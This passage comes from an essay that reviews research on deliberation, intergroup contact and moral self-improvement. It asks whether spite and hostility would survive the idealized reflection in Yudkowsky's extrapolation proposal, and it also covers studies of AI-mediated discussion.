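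Catholics and Protestants talked about the future of the local schools, a subject on which the two communities had reason to disagree. Fishkin and colleagues report that afterwards each group considered the other community more trustworthy and more open to reason.

This could reduce hostility that comes from fear, as when players destroyed a partner's money because they expected him to destroy theirs. It would do less for a man whose sister died in the bombing and who wants the bombers to suffer, because he can trust the Protestant or Catholic parents across the table and still want that. The poll also didn't ask the parents to discuss the killings, so their feelings toward each other may have improved because they had a practical problem to solve.

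### What people in Manchester still wanted

The first deliberative poll dealt with punishment directly. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, in *Considered Opinions*, describe how 301 British people met in Manchester in April 1994 to discuss what to do about crime. Participants rated policies on a five-point scale, where 5 was the strongest support:

| Policy | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Send more offenders to prison | 3.68 | 3.19 |
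| Give stiffer sentences generally | 4.18 | 3.79 |
| Give all murderers a life sentence | 4.33 | 3.99 |
| Make prison life tougher | 3.87 | 3.88 |
| Make a life sentence mean life | 4.48 | 4.45 |
| Use the death penalty for some crimes | 3.80 | 3.79 |

The first three changes were statistically significant. In all, answers to 12 of the 16 questions about punishment changed significantly, always in the milder direction. Participants also became less willing to risk convicting the innocent to punish the guilty. The researchers concluded that people still wanted harsh punishment after deliberating, but somewhat less harsh than before.

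The participants had learned that prison is expensive and may make criminals worse. The Independent's *New-style poll reveals people's real opinions* reports that the share who thought prison was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57% to 38%. As in the tests of Marshall's prediction, such facts seem to have reduced support for prison but not for the harsh measures that people may want as retribution.

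However, the questionnaire did not cover why people supported each policy, and they could have wanted tougher prisons as a deterrent. The average for the death penalty stayed steady only because individual changes cancelled out. About 42% of participants gave a different answer the second time, and 8% switched sides. Discussion evidently made some people more willing to see murderers hanged. There was no randomly chosen control group, so news about crime in the weeks between the two questionnaires could explain some of the changes.

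In *How Malleable Are Attitudes to Crime and Punishment?* (2002), Hough and Park analysed the same poll and concluded that attitudes to punishment can change when people learn more. Reformers still rely on this conclusion. Clinks' *How voluntary sector organisations can influence Public Opinion on Crime* (2025), a research review for charities, mainly emphasises deliberation as a way to change punitive attitudes. Deliberation may well reduce support for long sentences, but the Manchester participants supported hanging as strongly after deliberating as before.

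### Juries that became harsher

In other experiments, talking made people more punitive. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman (2000) formed over 500 mock juries from more than 3,000 people eligible for jury service. The jurors considered cases in which a company had injured someone. Each first decided alone how much the company should pay in punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate. The jury then had to agree on a figure.

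Juries systematically awarded more than the median (the middle) of the figures their members had favoured beforehand, which suggests that deliberation did more than average their opinions. In 27% of juries, the award was at least as high as the highest of those figures. For example, if six jurors had favoured $100,000, $200,000, $400,000, $600,000, $1 million and $2 million, the median would be $500,000, and such an award would be $2 million or more.

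Schkade and his co-authors call this a "severity shift" and attribute it to an asymmetry in the arguments. A juror who wants a higher award can say that the company must learn its lesson and that a small sum would make no difference to it, while a juror who wants a lower award seems to be making excuses for people who hurt a child. Since nobody knows what the right amount is, jurors who want a higher award can always ask for more.

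The jurors also rated how severely the company deserved punishment, on a scale with a fixed top. Discussion raised the ratings when jurors had started out severe and lowered them when they had started out mild. So it strengthened the attitude most of the jury already had, rather than making people harsher in general. When jurors were deciding on an amount of money, though, arguments for a higher amount had an extra advantage.

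Psychologists call this strengthening "group polarization". Fishkin and colleagues describe two mechanisms that Sunstein proposed. One is an unbalanced pool of arguments. If four villagers distrust a newcomer, each for a different reason, each leaves the conversation with all four reasons. The other is social comparison, in which people adjust their opinions to match those around them. A villager who was only slightly suspicious may express more suspicion than he feels to fit in, and the others then take it as confirmation of their own.

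The juries punished companies in invented cases, and nobody paid anything. Unlike participants in a deliberative poll, jurors also had to agree on a verdict, so some may have accepted an award they still thought too high.

### Talking to people who agree

The second mechanism should be strongest when people already share an opinion. In a 2007 study, Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together 63 people from Colorado. Small groups from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three subjects and the conservatives more conservative. Members of each group also agreed more with each other afterward, even when they stated their opinions anonymously, so they weren't just pretending to conform.

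These groups discussed policy, and a conservative can oppose civil unions without hating gay people. Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2013), in *Deliberation within and across Enclaves*, came closer to studying hostility by asking Finns to discuss immigration. They surveyed people around the city of Turku and invited only those who were clearly for or against immigration. Of the 207 who came, some joined groups that were all on one side, and others joined groups with four people from each side. All received the same short briefing and then talked for about four hours with a moderator. Participants were asked to respect each other's opinions and give reasons for their own.

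The scale below runs from 0 (against immigration) to 14 (in favour). The last column subtracts the change in the matching part of the control group, who only filled in questionnaires.

| Participants | Before | After | Change | Change beyond control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against, like-minded group | 5.05 | 5.73 | +0.67 | +0.17 |
| Against, mixed group | 4.33 | 6.12 | +1.80 | +1.30 |
| In favour, like-minded group | 10.44 | 10.73 | +0.29 | +0.80 |
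| In favour, mixed group | 9.95 | 9.90 | −0.06 | +0.45 |

Opponents of immigration became more tolerant even when they talked only to each other, which is the opposite of what happened in Colorado. Grönlund and his co-authors think the rules of discussion may be the reason. But opponents in the control group also became more tolerant, by 0.5 points, and supporters in the control group became less tolerant by the same amount. The researchers suggest that answering the questionnaires made people think. The shifts could also be a statistical effect of choosing people for their strong answers, since some will have answered more strongly than usual that day. In either case, four hours of talk among opponents of immigration added very little. It did not make them less tolerant, though, and three weeks later they had become slightly more tolerant still.

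Supporters who talked among themselves moved 0.8 points further in favour than the control group, so the rules did not stop like-minded people from becoming more extreme. Every kind of group moved toward tolerance, and the opponents who met the other side moved furthest. By the follow-up, 34 of the 86 opponents had crossed the middle of the scale, and no supporter had crossed it the other way.

How much participants learned about immigration did not predict how much their attitudes changed. Opponents of immigration who had an immigrant in their group became more tolerant than other opponents, and people in mixed groups became less tolerant if they found the discussion tense. Grönlund, Herne and Setälä (2017) also report that participants' empathy toward immigrants increased (*Empathy in a Citizen Deliberation Experiment*).

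The 97 invited opponents who did not come to the discussion were significantly more hostile than the 86 who did. We therefore know least about the most hostile people, whose reactions matter most here. A man who hates immigrants might have softened if he had come, or he might have ruined the discussion for everyone else.

### What makes the difference

The harsher groups differed from the milder ones in several ways. The Colorado groups were like-minded and had neither moderators nor balanced briefings, while the Dallas groups were mixed and had both. Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Kimmo Grönlund (2019) separated two of these factors by comparing like-minded Finnish groups with and without a facilitator and rules of discussion. Only the groups without them became more extreme. This supports the explanation Grönlund and his co-authors gave for their earlier result, at least for opponents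 of immigration.

Mixed membership has the clearest effect on hostile people, because it accounts for most of the difference between 0.17 and 1.30 in the table. But a group can contain every kind of person and still lean one way. The mock jurors were ordinary citizens, but most of them were already angry about the same case, so they became harsher.

Prior opinion doesn't settle the matter either. The people in Manchester started near the most punitive end of the scale on several questions, and they still became milder on most of them. Unlike the jurors, they had a briefing and experts who argued against prison. They also discussed crime in general, whereas each jury considered a particular victim. Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson found that people support deterrence in general but punish individual offenders according to what they deserve, so the Manchester participants might not have become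 milder if they had spent the weekend discussing one brutal murder.

Knowing who someone is seems to help less in predicting how their opinion will shift. In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) found no difference in social background, thinking or emotional tendencies between the Finns who became more extreme and those who became more moderate.

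### Letting an AI run the discussion

A human moderator can handle about a dozen people at a time. Fishkin and colleagues mention that software can now moderate many small groups by video. Other researchers have given AI a larger role.

Michael Henry Tessler and co-authors (2024) trained an AI mediator on written opinions from British participants. The mediator drafted a statement that the whole group might accept, then revised it in response to their criticisms. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups became less divided on questions such as whether to lower the voting age. The study measured agreement on such questions, so it leaves open whether the process also reduces ill will between participants.

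Lisa Argyle and co-authors (2023) measured something closer to hostility. They paired Americans who disagreed about gun control to chat online, and in some pairs an AI suggested more polite or understanding ways for one person to phrase their messages. The other person then rated the conversation more highly and became more willing to let opponents express and argue for their views. Neither side changed its mind about guns. But this respect was partly a response to the AI's wording, and might not have survived reading the original messages.

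In a field experiment on the social network X during the 2024 election campaign, Tiziano Piccardi and co-authors (2025) used an AI to identify posts that expressed hatred of the other party or contempt for democracy. For about ten days, 1,256 users saw such posts either less often or more often than usual. On a 100-point scale, feelings toward the other party warmed by about two points among users who saw fewer of these posts and cooled by about two points among those who saw more. The users weren't deliberating, but the experiment is a fair test of Yudkowsky's suggestion that extrapolated people might leave out influences such as trash-talk television. Reducing such an influence made people slightly less hostile, so whoever decides what to leave out has some control over the result.

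### Who sets the rules

Yudkowsky's phrase about growing up farther together leaves open who talks to whom. A Finn who opposes immigration could spend his extrapolated years mainly among people who agree with him, as most people do in life, or constantly talking with people who don't. If the Finnish results are any guide, he would end up more tolerant in the second case.

Someone designing the idealized reflection might choose mixed groups and balanced briefings because they reduce hostility. Grönlund and colleagues note that many theorists expect deliberation to "launder" prejudice out of people's opinions. But choosing a procedure for that purpose would assume an answer to the question of whether spite and cruelty survive idealized reflection. Choosing the distant view of an injury for that purpose would make the same mistake.

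But another reason to choose these conditions is that people who hear both sides are less likely to be wrong. Even a man who hates immigrants would want the jury to hear both sides if he were on trial. He could accept mixed membership and a balanced briefing without knowing how they would affect his hatred, but he might reasonably object to the moderator. In Turku the moderators stepped in when someone made a crude or disrespectful remark, and he may think that a polite version of his opinion is no longer his opinion. The idealizer could let him speak as crudely as he likes, but the Finns who found their discussions tense became less tolerant than the others.

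Balance is also hard to define when nearly everyone agrees. In an extrapolation of all humanity, most disputes would have people on both sides, but almost everyone would start out agreeing that a man who tortures children should suffer for it. A moderator could make sure that people heard Greene's argument that desert is an illusion, but she would still have to decide whether to give it half the time or a share proportional to its few supporters.

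## Living and working with the other side

The Finns in Turku talked about immigration for only four hours. If people grew up farther together, they would also share schools, workplaces and football teams with people they dislike, and spend little of that time debating. The theory that such contact makes people less hostile is called the contact hypothesis. Gordon Allport gave it its classic form in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954).

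Allport expected contact between groups to reduce prejudice if they had equal status in the situation, shared a goal, cooperated to reach it, and had the support of authorities, law or custom for their meeting. He warned that casual contact might only cause more trouble. A landowner who sees his labourers every day meets almost none of these four conditions. Two masons from hostile villages meet all of them if they earn the same wage for building the same wall and both village councils approve.

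In *How does intergroup contact reduce prejudice?*, Pettigrew and Tropp (2008) tested three explanations of how contact works. People may learn more about the other group, feel less anxious about meeting its members, or find it easier to empathize with them. Knowledge can correct slanders, less anxiety should calm people who attack because they expect an attack, and empathy could give an indifferent person some concern for his victims. It is less clear how any of them would affect the desire to see a guilty person suffer. The woman whose brother was murdered could share an office with the murderer's cousins, come to like them, and still want him to suffer.

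### A shrinking effect

In *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory*, Pettigrew and Tropp (2006) combined 515 studies of about 250,000 people in 38 countries. In 94% of the samples, people who had more contact with a group were less prejudiced against it, though the average correlation was modest (about −0.21). The improvement usually extended beyond the people someone had met to the rest of their group. Contact seemed to help even when it did not meet Allport's conditions.

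But 71% of these studies were surveys, and only 5% were experiments. A man who hates Muslims will avoid them and so report little contact, which means that prejudice may reduce contact rather than contact reducing prejudice. Pettigrew and Tropp argued that this does not explain their result, but only random assignment can rule it out.

Paluck, Green and Green (2019) reviewed only experiments that assigned contact between groups at random and measured its effects at least a day later. Contact reduced prejudice in 24 of the 27 experiments they found. However, larger experiments tended to find weaker effects, which suggests that some small experiments with disappointing results were never published. Contact worked best against prejudice toward disabled people. For ethnic, racial and religious prejudice and prejudice against immigrants, the average reduction was 0.25 standard deviations. No experiment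 on ethnic or racial prejudice included anyone over 25. In the three experiments whose researchers committed to an analysis plan in advance, the average reduction was 0.016 standard deviations, which is practically nothing.

Researchers have since run many more experiments of this stricter kind. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, collected 41 with 39,623 participants, and counted only the outcomes that the researchers had named beforehand as their main ones. In about half of these experiments the average participant was over 25. Lowe also describes a review by Gwen-Jiro Clochard (2024), which falls between the other two in strictness and in its result:

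| Review | Evidence | Average improvement (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew and Tropp | 515 studies, mostly surveys | 0.43 |
| Paluck and colleagues | 27 randomized experiments | 0.39 |
| Clochard | 44 papers reporting experiments | 0.22 |
| Lowe | 41 preregistered experiments | 0.08 |

An improvement of 0.08 would raise the share of people willing to work with someone from the other group from 50% to 54%. When contact was combined with something else, such as job training, the average improvement was 0.13. The effects tended to be smaller when researchers measured choices with real stakes instead of opinions, so some participants may have given the answers they thought researchers wanted.

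Face-to-face contact that met all four of Allport's conditions did no better than the rest, but experiments that vary one condition usually find that it helps. In Mexico, supporters of rival parties became more tolerant after working together on a ten-minute task, whether or not their answers counted equally toward the reward, but the change lasted only among those with equal status. In a factory in West Bengal, working with Muslims improved Hindus' attitudes toward them only when the tasks required close coordination, even though mixed teams were less productive at those tasks. The conditions seem to strengthen the effects of contact, but not to make them large.

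### Footballers in Iraq

Mousa (2020), in *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, studied Christians whom the Islamic State (ISIS) had driven from their homes. Many Christians in the region believed their Muslim neighbours had helped ISIS. Mousa invited amateur Christian football teams in two cities to play in two-month leagues, and told them each team would receive three extra players who might not be Christian. She then randomly assigned each team either three Muslims or three more Christians. Local Christian leaders supported the leagues, and the rules gave the newcomers roughly equal playing time, so the mixed teams nearly met Allport's conditions.

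Afterwards, Christians with Muslim teammates were 26 percentage points more likely than those without to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize. They were also 13 points more likely to be willing to join a mixed team next season. Six months later, they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims at least once a week. The habit of playing with the same people doesn't fully explain this, since 15% of the mixed teams had recruited more Muslim players.

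Mousa also tested how the players behaved away from football. She gave each player an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city 40 minutes' drive away. She also invited them to a mixed neighbourhood dinner and let them donate their $1 survey fee to either a Christian organization or one that helped both groups. Having Muslim teammates made no detectable difference to any of these choices. It did make players more likely to agree that dividing Iraq into ethnic and religious groups is arbitrary, but they were no more comfortable with Muslim neighbours and blamed Muslims just as much for what Christians had suffered.

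Driving to Mosul takes more time and courage than voting for a footballer, which may explain part of the difference. It can't explain why blame stayed the same, because giving a milder answer on a questionnaire takes neither. A player could apparently train with Muslims every week and still blame Sunni Arabs as a group for his exile. The Spanish participants who noticed their own double standard about collective blame changed their minds, so argument may reduce this kind of blame more than friendship does.

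### Computer classes in Nigeria

Riots between Christians and Muslims have killed thousands of people in and around the Nigerian city of Kaduna since 2000. Scacco and Warren (2018), in *Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?*, drew a random sample of 849 men aged 18 to 25 from the city's poor, riot-prone neighbourhoods. They invited 549 of the men to a free computer course that met four hours a week for sixteen weeks. Some classes were mixed, and others had students of only one religion. Students worked in pairs on a shared laptop, and the course included no lectures about peace.

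Four to six weeks after the course, the men privately rated how well words such as "fanatical", "ungrateful" and "peaceful" described the other religious group. The mixed classes had not changed these opinions.

The men also played games with real money, including one in which they could give some to another person and one in which they could destroy another person's money. Men from mixed classes discriminated less against people of the other religion than men from single-religion classes, but only slightly less than men who had taken no course. Most of the difference between the two kinds of class arose because the single-religion classes made their students discriminate more.

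Discrimination can increase without hostility increasing. Suppose a man would have given 40 naira to a stranger of the other religion and 50 to one of his own. After sixteen weeks in a class with only his own religion, he gives 45 and 65. The gap has doubled, although he gives more to both. According to Lowe's review, roughly this happened in the giving game. Men from single-religion classes gave more to everyone, but especially to their own group. This looks like the loyalty that Brewer distinguishes from hatred of outsiders. Time spent with one's own group also does not always widen the gap, since Lowe found no such pattern across the five experiments that allow a test.

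### Teammates and opponents in India

In Iraq and Nigeria, people met the other group as partners. *Types of Contact* (Lowe 2021) also examines what happens when people meet as rivals. Lowe recruited 1,261 men from different castes in Uttar Pradesh, according to ThePrint, and the experiment's eight cricket leagues played 640 matches. He randomly assigned men to single-caste teams, mixed teams or a control group that did not play. He also chose each team's opponents at random, so the number of opponents from other castes varied widely from man to man.

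Having teammates from other castes led to more friendships and more efficient trade across caste lines, and reduced favouritism toward one's own caste. Men whose teammates all came from other castes later picked about 50% more players from other castes for a future team. Facing opponents from other castes generally led to fewer cross-caste friendships and less efficient trade, though Lowe's later review describes these negative effects as imprecise. Overall, the leagues brought the castes closer.

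Teammates and opponents play by the same rules, but only teammates want the same result. They seemed to share that goal even when there was some rivalry within the team. Lowe paid some teams for joint performance and paid players on other teams for individual performance, and contact between teammates worked about equally well under both arrangements.

This matters for growing up farther together, because the people in an extrapolation could easily be opponents. Two peoples who claim the same valley would spend fifty years meeting as rivals. If both cared more about peace than about the valley, they would have a common goal, but then much of the hostility would already have a solution.

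### When contact makes things worse

Contact can increase hostility, especially when people only notice each other. Paluck and colleagues describe an experiment by Ryan Enos (2014), who had Spanish speakers wait at commuter train stations in the United States. The other passengers saw and heard them without interacting, and became more prejudiced.

Unpleasant encounters may also have more influence than pleasant ones. In surveys in Australia and the United States, Fiona Kate Barlow and co-authors (2012) found that bad contact predicted prejudice more strongly than good contact predicted tolerance. If so, a man who has eight pleasant conversations with immigrants and two nasty ones might dislike immigrants more than before. People who had a bad encounter may also remember more bad encounters, so surveys can't prove that the encounters caused the prejudice. Mousa notes that contact is more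 likely to go badly between groups with a recent history of violence, where its help is most needed.

Even friendly, well-organized contact sometimes backfires. In one experiment that Lowe reviews, Lebanese and Syrian adolescents attended a twelve-week support programme. Those in mixed classes expressed less prejudice afterwards, but were five percentage points less likely to attend an event about the other group's culture. In another, Hindu boys at a holiday camp in India were less willing to play with an unfamiliar Muslim when half their team was Muslim than when a fifth of it was. However, the campers had better relations with the other religion than boys who did not go to camp, and their new friendships lasted at least a year. The first few Muslim teammates may have helped while further ones did not, or the boys may have temporarily tired of mixed company.

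### From one person to a whole group

Contact improved relations with the people someone had met by 0.14 to 0.2 standard deviations more than it improved attitudes or behaviour toward their group, in experiments that measured both. Lowe calls this a generalization problem, but cautions that few experiments allow the comparison. The Iraqi and Indian leagues both fit the pattern. In the Indian leagues, men also made friends and traded with players from other castes who had not been on their team, but less than they did with teammates from other castes.

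People who like one member of a group may not come to like the rest, because they treat that person as an exception. In 1943 Heinrich Himmler complained to SS officers that every German had one decent Jew he wanted to spare. A German who reasoned this way could remain just as willing to see the rest deported.

A man who has met forty friendly Muslims and considers every one an exception is reasoning badly, and the first two operations should correct him. But refusing to generalize can be reasonable when the sample is untypical. The Muslims in the Iraqi leagues had all fled ISIS themselves, so a Christian could learn little from them about Muslims who had supported it, and his remaining suspicion might be sensible.

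Meeting more members of the other group might help. Anujit Chakraborty and co-authors (2024), whose experiment Lowe describes, had Hindus work either with the same Muslim for six days or with a different one each day. Working with one person was better for building ties. Only those who worked with several Muslims changed their beliefs about Muslims in general, and neither set of participants changed their behaviour toward Muslims in general. Half of the experiments in Lowe's review introduced participants to only one member of the other group, so they may underestimate the effect of meeting many.

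Asking people to think about the other group sometimes works better than introducing them to a member. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla sent canvassers, some of them transgender, to homes in Florida to talk with residents about transgender people and encourage them to take a transgender person's perspective. In Lowe's reanalysis, the conversation increased tolerance by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, while meeting a transgender canvasser added about 0.1 at first and had no clear effect later. Living and working together may therefore reduce hostility more if people also reflect on the experience.

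### Who took part

Scacco and Warren randomly sampled men in Kaduna from places where riots had happened and presented the study as one about job training, so the men were not volunteering for a peace programme. But they left out six neighbourhoods that might have harboured active cells of Boko Haram, an armed Islamist group. In Iraq, Mousa recruited 42 of the roughly 45 Christian teams in the area, so her leagues did not attract only the most tolerant footballers. She excluded Muslims who had not been displaced, partly to avoid exposing the Christians to possible ISIS collaborators.

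These precautions were sensible, but they meant that the experiments mostly studied the neighbours and victims of violent men rather than the violent men themselves. Many participants probably disliked or feared the other group, but we don't know how many wanted to hurt it. The experiments also didn't try to find sadists. Closer contact would give a sadist an easier victim, and knowing the victim well would help the sadist hurt him.

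### Longer than any experiment

The median contact in Lowe's sample lasted only one hour, which may limit what its small average effect can show about fifty years of contact. However, the longest experiments did not find larger effects. In Norway, army recruits who shared a room for eight weeks spent over a thousand hours together. Those who lived with ethnic minorities thought better of immigrants' work ethic afterwards, but were no more likely to think that immigrants made Norway a better place to live. Men who lived with women became more egalitarian, but this change had disappeared six months later. In Hungarian schools, sitting at neighbouring desks for several hundred hours did not detectably reduce ethnic discrimination.

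Most of these people did not start as bitter enemies, so they had less hostility to lose. Fifty years would also include things that eight weeks in a barracks can't, such as marriages between the groups and grandchildren who belong to both. But Christians and Muslims lived near each other in Kaduna before the riots that drove them into separate districts, and many displaced Iraqi Christians blamed people they had lived beside. Real neighbours rarely have equal status and common goals for generations. An extrapolation could include these conditions, but it would then predict what people would want after living in a much fairer world than ours.

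The conditions around contact may matter more than the meetings themselves. *How contact can promote societal change amid conflict* (Grady, Wolfe and colleagues, 2023) tested an eighteen-month programme for farmers and herders in Nigeria whose groups were fighting. Ten communities formed mixed committees, which received $27,000 to spend on shared projects such as boreholes, and their leaders got help with mediation. People in these communities, most of whom had never sat on a committee, reported better attitudes and felt safer than people in five communities without the programme. They may have changed because they saw others cooperating, or because they now had more water and less to fight about, like the two villages that needed a second well.

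If longer contact works as these experiments suggest, a hostile man would probably make friends on the other side and want to protect them, but he might still want the rest of their group to suffer. In ordinary life those friendships could do a great deal of good, because he might hide his friends from a mob or refuse to join it. An AI acting on his idealized wishes would also need to know what he wants for the millions of people he never met. Because of his friendships, he might want those people left alone too, or he might want only his friends spared.

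## Whether people want to be rid of their own hostility

A footballer who likes his Muslim teammates but still blames Muslims in general might wish to be rid of that hostility. Yudkowsky's third operation, becoming more the person one wishes to be, would act on that wish, as it does on Fred's. How much hostility the operation would remove depends on how many people have such a wish.

### The emotions and traits people say they want

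In *The secret to happiness* (2017), Maya Tamir and colleagues asked about 2,300 students in eight countries, including Brazil, Ghana, Israel and China, which emotions they felt and which they wanted to feel. Most wanted more pleasant emotions and fewer unpleasant ones. But about 10% wanted to feel more anger, hatred and similar emotions than they did, and about 11% wanted to feel less love and empathy.

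Tamir's example is someone who reads about child abuse, feels no anger and thinks she should. She wants the anger because it fits her values, and she may not want anyone to suffer. So we can't take the 10% as the share of people who wish they were crueller. It also leaves out anyone who hates his brother every day, is satisfied with that and so doesn't want to hate him more. The third operation would not change his hatred. A student who wants to feel less hatred may only find the feeling unpleasant, and might be happy to go on wishing his enemy harm in a calmer mood.

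Tamir and her colleagues also found that people were happier when they felt the emotions they wanted to feel, even if they wanted more unpleasant emotions. The finding is a correlation, but it suggests that someone who feels as much hatred as he thinks he ought to may lack the unhappiness that would prompt him to change.

The British Psychological Society mentions a 2016 study in which 78% of participants wanted more of at least one of five broad personality traits, such as extraversion. For *Do People Want to Be More Moral?* (2020), Jessie Sun and Geoffrey Goodwin had 800 people rate their own traits and how much they wanted to change each one. Another 958 people who knew them well rated the participants' traits and how much they wanted the participants to change. People were less interested in becoming more honest, compassionate or fair than in becoming less anxious or more productive,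 even after Sun and Goodwin accounted for people's current levels of each trait.

In general, people most wanted to improve the traits they were weakest in, but this was less true of moral traits. A disorganized person usually wants to be more organized, but a callous person is less likely to want to be more compassionate. The third operation, self-improvement, depends on the least kind people having the strongest wish to be kinder.

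Friends and relatives also gave moral improvement a low priority, but they knew the people they were rating well and presumably got on with most of them. Harriet's friends may be quite happy with how she is, but the co-worker she wants to see fail might give her moral improvement a higher priority.

Sun and Jonathan Berman's *What's In It for Me?* (2025), which reports four studies with 966 participants, found that people gave moral improvement a low priority because they thought they were already highly moral and expected other improvements to do more for their happiness and goals. They did not think moral traits were harder to change. According to London Business School's *What's in it for me?*, they also didn't think becoming more moral would have any downsides for them. Berman adds that people tend to compare themselves with the worst behaviour they know of, which makes it easy to feel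 moral enough.

Idealization would weaken both reasons. A man who thinks he is fair to immigrants might change his mind if he saw a full record of how he treats them, as the campaigner against green shoes did when he saw his own bitterness. The second reason depends partly on people having limited time and willpower. Someone who can work on only one fault may sensibly work on his disorganization rather than his coldness, but he might change both if he could do so without effort. The low priority people give to changing a trait is therefore weak evidence that they would refuse to change it.

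However, learning the truth about themselves doesn't always make people want to improve. Leach and Iyer (2023), reviewing research on moral self-improvement, argue that the wish to see oneself as good and consistent can be stronger than the wish to improve. The man with the record of his behaviour could avoid the discomfort by deciding that the immigrants had deserved how he treated them.

In *How and Why People Want to Be More Moral*, Sun, Goodwin and three co-authors asked 1,818 people to describe a moral change they could make. The most common answer was to become more compassionate, and people more often wanted to do more good than to do less harm. They were most motivated when they expected the change to benefit themselves. But PsyPost's *New study provides insights on people's motivations to be moral* (2023) notes that people may not have been trying to make the changes they described.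 Someone can also become more compassionate in one way, such as by visiting his mother more often, without changing what he wants for his enemies.

### Offering people a pill

A wish that is easy to express may disappear once there is a real way to fulfil it. Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to improve various traits. People were much more reluctant to change traits they considered fundamental to who they are. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) lists the nineteen traits in the order people ranked them, from reflexes as the least fundamental to empathy and kindness as the most. They worried mainly that they would no longer be authentic.

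Whether people thought a drug was morally acceptable strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it. Someone can approve of a drug that makes people kinder without wanting to take it themselves.

The reluctance disappeared when an advertising slogan presented the drug as enabling people to be who they fundamentally are, rather than as improving them. The slogan gave no new information about what the drug does. An AI that asked people what they want to become could therefore get different answers by describing the same change in different words, and it would have to decide which description was fair.

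People also seem to object more to the drug than to the result. Specker, Schermer and Reiner (2017), in *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement. Evidence that Means Matter Morally*, asked 293 Americans about a programme to increase the empathy of a 13-year-old who bullies another pupil. Some read that the programme used a pill, others that it used a video game. According to *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters*, respondents disapproved of using a drug to make someone more moral but were open to other ways of doing it. They were judging a treatment for a child, though, and adults may have different standards for themselves.

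Someone who refuses to become kinder may still want to be less cruel. The nineteen traits included kindness and empathy but not spite or hatred, so Harriet could turn down the kindness pill because she thinks she is kind enough, and gladly take one that removed only her wish to see her co-worker suffer. The philosopher Thomas Douglas gives an example of this narrower kind of change in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* (2011). James, a judge who grew up among racists, knows that feelings from his childhood still make him harsher toward Black defendants, and a drug would reduce this bias.

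Douglas is answering the philosopher John Harris, who thinks that prejudice usually rests on false beliefs and that education is the obvious cure. Douglas replies that a feeling can outlast a belief or exist without one, and that a treatment can work without touching the cause, as painkillers do. Harris also worries about losing the freedom to do wrong. Douglas answers that a drug that removes a bias James doesn't want makes him freer to act on his own judgement. This defence depends on James disowning the feeling, so it would not work for a judge who thinks his harshness is wisdom.

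### What happens when people try

*Change goals robustly predict trait growth* (2020), which pools data from a dozen studies, found that people tend to change in the direction they want. But the effect was among the smallest for agreeableness, the trait that includes kindness and consideration. Over sixteen weeks, people with a strong wish to become more agreeable gained about 0.05 standard deviations more than people with an average wish, roughly enough to move someone from the middle of a group of 100 people up two places. The difference for extraversion was 0.16.

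Deliberate practice may do more. The psychologist Nathan Hudson followed 467 people for sixteen weeks to study the "dark triad" of manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy (roughly, callousness combined with impulsiveness). On the whole, participants did not want to change their levels of these traits, but Hudson gave them small tasks meant to make them more agreeable. The tasks included asking a stranger about themselves and giving to charity money the participants would normally have spent on themselves, according to *A surprising way to tamp down ugly Dark Triad personality traits*, an account by his university, SMU. All three traits declined, even in people who had said they wanted more of them.

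These people also said they wanted to become more agreeable. They may have seen no conflict, since a salesman who likes using people has good reason to want to be pleasant company. Hudson said that people high in such traits may see them "as an asset that helps them attain goals" (Medical Xpress, 2022). If the salesman sees his manipulativeness that way, the tasks made him more agreeable, as he wanted, by reducing a trait he valued. Whether he became more like the person he wished to be depends on which of the two matters more to him, and his lower score doesn't show that.

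The scores also came from questionnaires, and after four months of kind deeds someone might describe himself as less selfish because he remembers the deeds or knows what the tasks were for. The dark triad doesn't include sadism, and a manipulative man who has become a little more considerate may never have wanted anyone to suffer.

Studies of forgiveness are closer to the hostility that matters here, because the participants start with a particular grievance. Man Yee Ho and co-authors (2024) gave a self-help workbook to people in Colombia, Hong Kong, Indonesia, South Africa and Ukraine. In exercises that take a few hours, readers recall a hurt, try to understand why the offender did it, and remember a time when someone forgave them. They then decide to forgive as a gift to the offender, commit themselves to it, and prepare for moments when the anger returns. The researchers randomly assigned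 4,598 people to start at once or two weeks later. After two weeks, those who had started were 0.53 standard deviations less unforgiving than those still waiting, and somewhat less depressed and anxious.

This is a large effect for something so short, and the trial was much bigger than most. But the people who were waiting had received nothing, so some of the difference may come from the attention or from expecting to improve. Two weeks is also about as long as the effects of many treatments for partisan hatred last. Researchers often measure unforgiveness by asking about avoiding the offender as well as wanting him to suffer. A woman who can now bear to be in the same room as her brother's murderer may be more forgiving on such a scale and still think he belongs in prison, and many advocates of forgiveness would see no conflict between the two.

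Compassion training is meant to change how people feel about others in general, often through meditation in which they wish themselves well, then friends, strangers and people they find difficult. Helen Weng and co-authors (2013) had 41 people practise for half an hour a day for two weeks. Twenty practised compassion, and the rest learned to reinterpret upsetting events. All then watched one player share money unfairly with another, and could spend their own money to make the unfair player give the victim twice what they spent. The compassion group spent $1.14 on average, and the other group $0.62.

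Weng and her co-authors treated this as altruism, and the victim did benefit. But each dollar spent also took two dollars from the unfair player, so the participants may have become more compassionate toward the victim, angrier with the offender, or both. Anne Böckler, Tania Singer and colleagues (2018) measured generosity and punishment separately during nine months of mental training. Three months of exercises in compassion and related feelings made people more generous. None of the exercises changed how people enforced fairness norms, which included paying to punish those who broke them. People's reports of becoming more helpful were unrelated to changes in their behaviour, which is another reason to be careful with Hudson's questionnaires.

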